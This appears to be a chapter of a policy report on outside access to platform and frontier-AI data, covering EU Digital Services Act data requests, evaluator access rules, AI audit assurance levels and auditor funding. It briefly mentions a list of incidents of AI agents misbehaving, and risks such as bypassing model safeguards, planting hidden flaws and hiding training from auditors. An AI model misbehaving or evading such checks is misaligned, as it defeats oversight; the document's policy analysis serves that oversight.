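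In that earlier edition of *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) noted that much of the research tested adults or lasted for a single session of about 20 minutes. AI improved students' work while they had it, but results were mixed when they worked without it. If a study measures only the work students do with AI, researchers could mistake the AI's help for learning.

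Pooling weak studies does not produce strong evidence. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 39 papers that pool earlier research on AI in education. All of them reached a favourable conclusion, and the auditors found serious flaws that peer review had missed.

But the number of good experiments is growing quickly. In January 2026, Deming, the Harvard economist who worked on OpenAI's usage study, could find only a few high-quality studies of AI in education, and they showed that using AI without guardrails harmed learning. By November, Deming had read more than 75, most of them randomised trials, and found some cause for optimism (Deming, 2026, *The education of an AI skeptic*). Most of these studies measure what students learn. In their review, Fesler and colleagues found that causal research had left AI's effects on students' emotional and social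 development "largely unexamined".

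## What can the law make companies open to researchers?

EU law can force the largest online platforms to give researchers internal data, and the same duties apply to ChatGPT from January 2027. But more than ten months after the procedure for requesting this data opened, regulators had not approved any requests. For frontier AI models, the rules in Europe and the United States mostly require companies to publish reports and inform governments. These rules give independent researchers few rights.

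### Public data and internal data

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act creates two routes:

| | Public data | Internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Posts and view counts that any user could see | What individual users saw, how the ranking works, results of the company's own tests |
| Who can apply | Academics and non-profit groups | Researchers at universities and other research organisations |
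| Who decides | The platform | A national regulator |

Researchers must check whether public data would meet their needs before they ask for internal data, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

On both routes, the research must concern a "systemic risk" in the EU that comes from a platform's design, functioning or use. The Act names four kinds: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights, including media freedom; harm to elections, public debate or security; and harm to public health, children or people's well-being. Most questions in the feed and deactivation experiments would fit one of these, but a study of American voters alone would not qualify. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* explains that the researchers themselves can work anywhere in the world.

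### An application, step by step

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure for internal data:

1. The researchers choose the data. Each platform must publish a catalogue of what it holds, but they may ask for things the catalogue leaves out.
2. They show that they qualify. Each must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and promise to publish the results free of charge. They must also disclose their funding, justify the data and time periods they want, and explain how they will protect the data.
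3. They apply through an online portal, either to their own country's regulator or to the one where the platform has its EU base. The second regulator decides in both cases, and for most large platforms it is Ireland's. It has 80 working days, which it can extend.
4. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" with a deadline and the means of access. The researchers may receive the data directly or have to analyse it in a secure computing environment.
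5. The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that sharing it would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. The regulator decides, and a company that disagrees can ask for mediation at its own expense.

A company's commercial interests may justify stricter conditions but not an automatic refusal. The regulator can choose whether to take part in mediation. If it does, the whole process can take nearly eight months, even when everyone meets the deadlines. The company can also go to court. According to the law firm Matheson, a company that thinks a researcher is entitled to no data may need to use Irish appeal routes.

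Researchers can request data including logs of changes to a platform's moderation systems. Such logs would have settled much of the dispute over Facebook's emergency measures in 2020.

### The first requests

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how the Irish regulator rejected their team's request for TikTok data. The team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar, wanted to study paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research tools did not return, and for internal material such as reported posts and moderation guidelines. Their application went in on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and was rejected the following February.

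The application failed five of seven criteria. The team did not even prove that they worked at universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority. They had prepared the application like a research grant proposal, but found that it was a legal procedure requiring university lawyers, data protection officers and security staff. They accept the high standard of proof because the data is so sensitive, and admit that they applied before regulators had published much guidance.

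The application for TikTok data failed before the company had to answer it. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) contains notes on a September conference talk in which Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said that none had been approved. Weller also found the platforms' data catalogues superficial, which makes it harder for researchers to know what to ask for.

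Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) disagree. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, they write that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites. But AlgorithmWatch itself says only that it has requested access, so Vermeulen and Lemoine may have mistaken the request for an approval.

A slow first year is unsurprising for a new legal procedure, but it means nobody yet knows how strongly the companies will resist when a regulator orders them to hand over data.

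### Fines over public data

X ended free data access for academics in 2023 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The decision also covered X's blue checkmarks and advertisement archive. A Republican-led US House committee later released a document about the fine, calling it a secret censorship ruling, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*.

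In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were breaking the rules on researchers' access to public data. It objected to burdensome procedures and to tools that gave researchers incomplete or unreliable data. Companies can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission makes a ruling.

### What users see and what researchers get

In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) measured how incomplete the data is that Meta and TikTok provide through their research interfaces. They ran one scripted account on Instagram before the 2024 US election and one on TikTok before the 2025 German election. The accounts interacted mainly with political content, and the researchers saved more than 4,000 recommended posts. When they looked for the same posts through the research interfaces, they could retrieve about 50% of the Instagram posts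 and 75% of the TikTok posts.

The Instagram figure is out of date. For much of the study, Meta gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers. It lowered the minimum to 1,000 in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. The current rule would exclude only 2.5% of the same posts.

On TikTok, deletion probably explains most of the gap. By 4 March 2025, around when the researchers began their searches, 23% of the posts had disappeared from the platform. Only 54% of the political posts were still online, compared with 79% of the others. Some of the missing posts had broken TikTok's rules and users had withdrawn others, but the data does not show how many of each. Researchers who rely on the official interface would therefore miss much of the material that matters most for studying elections. They can't keep their own copies either, because TikTok requires them to refresh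 their data at least every 30 days and delete any posts that have disappeared.

The interfaces also leave out information about the posts they do return. For one Instagram post, a user's browser received 236 data fields and Meta's interface supplied 100. The names of some missing fields suggest that they record fact-checks or limits on a post's distribution. The platforms do not document these fields, so researchers have to guess partly at what they mean. Stories and livestreams are missing altogether, because they usually disappear before the interfaces are updated.

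Because the percentages are based on one account per platform, they may not apply to other users. But some of the gaps, such as the missing livestreams, result from the platforms' rules and affect every researcher.

### Can researchers order an experiment?

Under Article 40, researchers can ask for the results of a company's A/B tests, which show different versions of a feature to different users, but they can't make the company run a new test.

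Companies' past tests could be very useful to researchers. Companies constantly run tests on large random samples, and most results never leave the company. A researcher could in principle request data from a shelved experiment like Meta's Project Mercury, if they knew it existed and could show that it was relevant to risks in the EU. Internal records could also show when a new feature reached each country, which would let researchers make comparisons like the one between colleges that got Facebook at different times.

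But if a company has never tested a less hostile ranking, it has no results for researchers to request. Researchers would still need a partnership with the company or a browser extension to test one themselves.

### The first chatbot under the Act

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026) reports that it is the first AI chatbot to come under the Act. The legal question had been whether a service that writes answers instead of listing links counts as a search engine (Verfassungsblog, *Searching for Answers*, 2026).

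ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many ChatGPT conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine say it is unclear whether the new duties cover those conversations. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If regulators agree, researchers could ask for internal data on loneliness or emotional dependence; otherwise, researchers might get data only on how ChatGPT finds and cites sources.

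The right to public data will probably matter less for ChatGPT than for social media, because people's conversations with it are private.

### Rules for frontier models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce their risks. Developers can show that they comply by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused.

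Companies that sign the Code must have independent evaluators test a model before release, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed or the company searched early and could not find anyone qualified. Evaluators must get "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues point out that this can mean current best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and that the Code does not define what these standards mean in practice. They match the three standards to their own three access levels, but a company could argue that black-box testing is enough.

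The Code is more specific about the period after release. Companies must give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must not retaliate against these evaluators for testing or publishing, provided the evaluators follow rules such as not misusing people's data. Companies normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms protect evaluators better than the OpenAI contract that requires them to get written approval before publishing. But each company chooses the evaluators, using criteria it sets and publishes.

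American rules ask for less outside testing:

| Rule | Outside testing | What the public can read | What goes to officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Required of companies that sign, with exceptions | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risks | Full reports on each model |
| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | Not required, but companies must disclose how far outsiders took part | Safety plans and a report on each new model | Reports of serious incidents and summaries of risks from internal use |
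| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Not required | Safety plans | Reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |
| 2026 US federal framework | By the government, officially voluntary | Few details | Models, up to 30 days before release |

A company that used no outside evaluators can comply with California's law by reporting that it used none. It can also redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes if it explains the redactions.

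The federal framework comes from a June 2026 executive order that disclaims any licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

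Government testers can learn things that no academic could, and some of their results, such as a working method for making a pathogen, should stay secret. But if officials publish neither their methods nor their conclusions, outsiders cannot tell whether they tested a model well or had enough time.

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish their own risk assessments and reports by outside auditors each year. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call the documents long, legalistic and hard to understand, and describe a searchable library that Tech Policy Press built to help people use them. Anyone can read these reports, but checking their claims may still require internal data.

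### Testing without permission

Some researchers collect data without asking the company, for example with scripted accounts or by scraping (copying web pages automatically). *PETLP* (Oh, Vrakas and colleagues, 2025) warns that breaking a platform's terms of service can lead to an account ban, loss of data access or a lawsuit. EU copyright law lets research organisations analyse text and data that they can lawfully access, even if the platform's terms forbid it. Commercial companies do not have this right, and everyone must follow EU privacy law, which treats even public posts as personal data.

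Companies have blocked and sued people who studied their platforms. In August 2021, Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension collected the political ads that volunteers saw. The company cited its privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, but the agency replied that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had used scraped posts in its reports on hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. Defending against even a failed suit can take months of legal work, which may deter a small research team.

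Testing a chatbot also looks like attacking it. Someone checking whether a model will explain how to make a poison may send the same prompts as a poisoner. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and report flaws responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts without a fair review.

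Attackers could pose as researchers to exploit a safe harbour. Companies could reduce this risk by letting universities or another independent body vouch for testers, and by protecting only those who follow set rules. The EU Code's ban on retaliation is a narrower safe harbour because it covers evaluators to whom a company gives access, not people who test the public product uninvited.

### Privacy and trade secrets

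Platforms objected to Article 40, saying that their data was highly sensitive and that researchers might handle it carelessly. According to Bruns's notes, Weller replied that the same platforms regularly sell data. That is a fair answer for public posts but a weaker one for a record of everything a person has watched. The fear of misuse is reasonable, because the Cambridge Analytica scandal began with data that an academic's app had collected.

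A secure environment addresses much of the privacy objection, because the operator limits each researcher to the approved data and logs what they do. Unlike the 2020 election researchers, those with access under the delegated act can run the analysis themselves, and the company can't restrict standard analytical tools unless the regulator's request includes that restriction. Privacy protections can still make results harder to check. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect contracts to stop researchers from sharing the data with journal reviewers.

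AI companies worry more about trade secrets and misuse. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator could use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's design, or use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies might also carry know-how from one to another. Companies could reduce these risks with temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and interfaces that let evaluators study a model's internals without copying it. Setting these up takes staff time, but not much for a company that already has to build similar controls for its own employees.

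## How should outside access to frontier AI be arranged?

The company and the outside researchers should agree on the terms of access before the company releases a product, while it can still withhold the product from some users at random, start recording the changes it makes, and give up any veto over the results. Independent audits of whole companies could supplement this access, but the most demanding kinds are not yet possible, and nobody has settled who should pay for them.

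### Terms that answer past failures

Meta never gave its academic partners the details of the algorithm changes it made during the 2020 experiments, so an access agreement should require a dated log of changes. If researchers know that a company changed its ranking on 7 November, they can check whether the gap between the groups changed after that date.

For a chatbot, the log has to cover more than new models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists other changes that can alter a product's behaviour, such as new instructions, looser filters, extra tools, or different rules for passing requests between models. A company can keep sensitive entries secret and, on the day of each change, publish a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the entry that doesn't reveal its contents. An auditor who later reads the log can recompute the codes to confirm that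 nobody has rewritten it. The codes can't show that the log is complete, so outsiders should also send the product the same prompts every day and look for unexplained shifts in its responses.

Michael Wagner complained that the academics in the 2020 project had "independence by permission". To avoid this, an agreement has to let outsiders choose their questions and publish the answers. A company can't accept every proposal, since some would harm users or cost too much, but it can publish each refusal with a reason. Readers who knew that a company had allowed six experiments and refused four would be less likely to generalize six null results to the whole product.

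Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors in a draft and have its objections recorded. If the company refused access without good reason, the auditors would count that against it, as financial auditors do. Developers want more control. In the Frontier Model Forum report, they decide when and how deeply to involve assessors, and provide only the "minimum information necessary". But auditors often can't tell what is necessary until they have started work.

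An agreement made before release can also provide for withholding a new feature from a holdback group or launching it in random order. Researchers could then measure what happens when people start using the feature, which deactivation studies can't show.

Outsiders could estimate how often agents misbehave if they had records of both incidents and ordinary use. OpenAI's list of 19 cases doesn't show that rate. Suppose auditors check a random sample of 50,000 ordinary tasks and find 50 failures, of which the company's monitoring had caught 10. The failure rate is then about 1 in 1,000, and the company's own count is probably about a fifth of the true number.

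Finally, researchers need access to old versions. An AI company can store a model with its instructions, filters and settings, whereas nobody can restore the Facebook of 2020. If one evaluator reports a failure in March and another can't reproduce it in June, researchers could rerun the test on the March version to find out whether the company fixed the problem or the first test was wrong. This works for claims about what a system outputs, but a finding about how it affected users in March would still need a new study, because the users and their circumstances will have changed.

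### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to check AI companies' safety claims much as accountants check their finances. Brundage's institute, AVERI, promotes such audits, and several co-authors work for organisations that could carry them out. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how much they can establish and how much they take on trust.

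| Level | What auditors check | What they take on trust | Time and rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, by prompting several versions with filters on and off; some internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Key systems, with some access to internals; a sample of the company's own tests, which they repeat; decision records and staff interviews | That the parts they sampled are typical, and that the company isn't actively deceiving them | Months; $1 million or more |
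| AAL-3, high | Any system or decision, with full access to all models and continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years; several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Everything, including the hardware, with unannounced inspections and several separate teams | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography | Continuous; several million dollars a year |

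The higher levels cover the whole company because an accurate audit of one product can still mislead. The public chatbot may be well protected while staff use a more powerful model with fewer safeguards, or while a thief could copy the model from a poorly guarded server.

METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, such as interviews and internal records. But METR did not test the unreleased models, so it could not repeat the company's measurements.

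AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible, partly because auditors would have to rule out secret training runs, which requires accounting for nearly all of a company's computing power. If a company has a million chips and its records account for 97% of their work, the remaining 3% is equivalent to 30,000 chips running full time. The company could also falsify the records, so AAL-4 requires hardware that can prove what it has run. The tools for this are immature. When Brundage and colleagues wrote, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had tried one system for testing a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but only on small models that weren't in live use.

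Staff are scarce too. The paper estimates that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. It suggests that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon. For now, it recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

### Conclusions that lapse

An audit that was accurate when it ended can be wrong a week later. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as the model version and the filter settings. If one of these changed materially, the conclusion would lapse or drop to a lower level until someone rechecked it.

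Auditors would review practices that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor the live product for changes. For example, it could send the product a forbidden request every day and alert the auditor if the filters failed to block it. That might have exposed the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters much sooner.

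There is no agreement yet on how large an update must be to invalidate an audit's conclusions. If every small update does, no audit will ever be current, but a loose rule would leave outdated conclusions in force. The tests can also go out of date. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

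### Who pays the auditor, and who qualifies?

Six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) reports that the pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the audits. The pledge follows an accord the White House released in September. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord doesn't define who can act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and could benefit from strict entry rules, but the objection is sound because the accord would let a company hire a firm to audit safeguards that the firm had helped design.

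An auditor has a reason to please a client even when the fee doesn't depend on the result, because the client can choose someone else next year. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. That rule would be hard to apply in frontier AI because there are so few companies. An auditor that worked only for the six signatories and earned the same amount from each would get 17% of its fees from each client.

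There are several other ways to pay:

- Insurers could hire the auditors. They lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they want accurate answers. But an insurer's losses stop at the limit of the policy, which gives it little reason to investigate a disaster far beyond that limit.
- Developers could pay into a shared fund. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes this, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing the founders together. An auditor would no longer depend on one company, but it would still depend on the industry.
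- A regulator or independent body could collect the money and distribute it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would handle both funding and accreditation.

There is little evidence on which of these arrangements works best, so Brundage and colleagues don't choose among them. They would, however, bar companies from paying for their own AAL-3 audits. Who selects the auditor may matter more than who pays. If the company pays but an independent body picks the auditor and decides whether to renew the contract, the auditor has much less to gain by being lenient.

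Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors through a basic qualification and additional specialist ones, for example in biosecurity. An oversight body would inspect auditors' work and could withdraw their credentials. This body would be modeled on the board the United States created to oversee company auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. One way to check audit quality is to give two auditors the same evidence and see whether they reach the same conclusion.

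Auditors may also have ties to people other than their clients. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have been attacked for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe. Such ties don't show that a finding is wrong, but auditors should disclose them. A wider range of auditors would also make it easier to check whether findings depend on who did the work.

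### Leaks and theft

Companies have good reason to fear leaks. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers copies of its LLaMA model, and someone then put the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert use this case in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a Google-supported study for the British defence think tank RUSI.

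The study identifies seven security risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of how the company built it, tampering, bypassing its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that stays open after the work ends. It rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. Access to change a model's internals is the most dangerous, because someone could plant a hidden flaw or remove the safeguards. Prompting the model and seeing test results are among the least dangerous.

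The ratings draw on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, published research and known incidents, many of which did not involve evaluators. They indicate what could go wrong, but not how often it does. They also don't separate the risk that evaluators add from the risk that already exists. Anyone with an account can prompt a public chatbot, so letting an evaluator do the same adds little risk. Most of the added risk comes from unreleased models, versions without safeguards and access to model internals.

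Hurel and colleagues match each risk with technical, procedural and contractual controls, such as logging evaluators' sessions and requiring them to destroy data afterwards. For the deepest access, evaluators can work in an environment that doesn't let them export files. If Meta had shared LLaMA this way, the researchers would never have held a copy to leak. Evaluators who need to alter a model can work on an isolated copy, so nothing they do reaches the public product.

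Secrecy also affects what auditors can publish. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would get a summary that the auditor states is fair, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions. There was no such arbitrator when Anthropic removed most of METR's strongest evidence.

### Cost, privacy and false reassurance

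A frontier company can easily afford an AAL-1 audit, but the cost could stop a small start-up from launching a product. Large companies have more reason to worry about delay, since an audit lasting months may finish after the next model has come out. Auditors can reduce the delay by examining the company's procedures periodically and checking each release more briefly. A holdback doesn't delay a launch, because the study begins on launch day.

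Users have an interest in keeping their conversations private. For many questions, researchers need only totals, which the company can produce by running the researchers' code on its own records. But totals can expose individuals. If one table covers 51 people and the next covers the same group after one person has left, subtracting the second from the first reveals that person's data. The company can guard against this by withholding figures for small groups or adding a little random noise.

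The Facebook dataset that was missing half its American users showed the risk of relying on totals. Outsiders may not notice that a total is wrong if nobody independent can see the records behind it. A few auditors should therefore be able to inspect a random sample of records on the company's premises, with names removed and strict penalties for disclosure.

Audits could also make companies look safer than they are. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessments could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Desai gives the example of customers mistaking a favourable report with a narrow scope for approval of the whole system.

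Readers can make this mistake even when a conclusion is carefully worded. In Brundage and colleagues' example of an AAL-1 finding, a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. To interpret this null result, readers need to know how many attempts the auditors made, what access they had and what they left out. Brundage and colleagues would require reports to state their scope, exclusions and level of assurance. They also acknowledge that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards. Calling this work a "limited review" would make it harder for companies to oversell it.

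### An access agreement for a new chatbot feature

Suppose a company plans to give its chatbot a long-term memory, so that it can ask users about things they mentioned months ago. The chatbot has 10 million users. Before launch, the company and a university team sign an agreement with these terms:

- The company withholds the feature from a random 2% of users, or 200,000 people, for a year. The other 9.8 million get it at launch.
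- Both groups get every other update, and the company logs each one.
- The researchers choose and register their outcomes in advance. They survey consenting users about loneliness and time spent with other people, and get totals from the usage and incident records of both groups.
- The company has 30 days to check a paper for private or dangerous information, but it can't block publication.
- An independent committee can end the holdback or recommend withdrawing the feature if the results show clear benefit or harm.
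- The company keeps the launch version available to researchers for two years afterwards.

The team invites all 200,000 people in the holdback group to take the survey, along with 200,000 others. If 5% of each group respond, each group will have 10,000 responses. A simple comparison then has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.04 standard deviations, which is smaller than the effect that leaving Facebook in 2020 had on people's mood.

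This difference is an intention-to-treat effect. If only a fifth of users turn the memory on, and it makes them lonelier by 0.10 SD, the average difference is 0.02 SD, which the survey will probably miss. The result could also mislead if the feature affects who responds. For example, people who have grown attached to the chatbot might be more willing to answer its maker's survey. The team could check for this by comparing the usage records of respondents and non-respondents.

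The company's records cover everyone, so they can show changes in less common events, such as users telling the chatbot about a mental-health crisis. The table shows the size of increase that the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting over the year.

| Share of users affected without the feature | Expected cases in the holdback group | Increase the study could detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,000 | To 1.06 times the original rate |
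| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | To 1.2 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | To 1.8 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | To about 4.5 times |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.2 | To about 20 times |

People may confide more in a chatbot that remembers them, so recorded crises could increase even if actual crises did not. The researchers would need to compare the records with the survey answers.

The study would measure the effect of adding memory to a chatbot that people already use, not the effect of chatbots in general. It also would not show what happens when everyone has the feature, because most of the holdback group's friends who use the chatbot would have it. To measure that, the company would have to launch the feature town by town in random order. Some people in the holdback group might also switch to a rival chatbot with memory, which would make the measured effect smaller.

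### Where the comparison with social media fails

Most of the social media research in this field measures average effects, such as a small change in polarization across millions of people. Researchers can learn little from averages about the rarest harms. Suppose the memory feature makes a one-in-a-million event ten times as common. It would cause about 88 extra cases among the 9.8 million people who have it, on top of the 10 that would have happened anyway. The holdback group would probably have no cases. But if the feature made no difference and the same 98 cases fell at random among all 10 million users, the holdback group would still have a 14% chance of having none, so the comparison could not show that the feature caused the extra cases.

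Incident records might give investigators a specific cause to test. If they read the 98 cases and found that the chatbot had brought up an old conversation just before most of them, they could replay the conversations on the stored version with the memory switched off and see whether its answers changed.

Comparing users who have a feature with users who don't won't work for catastrophic harms. If one person used a chatbot to help make a dangerous pathogen, the victims could include people with the feature, people without it and people who had never used a chatbot. The two groups might suffer equally, so the study would find no difference. Researchers also can't wait for a year's data, because even one case would be unacceptable.

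Outsiders have to look for these failures before they happen. They need to test models without safeguards, search their internals for behaviour that prompting might miss, and try to break the filters and the company's security. Outsiders can also learn from near misses. If a filter stops someone seeking help with a weapon, auditors can find out which earlier safeguards failed and whether anything else would have stopped the attempt.
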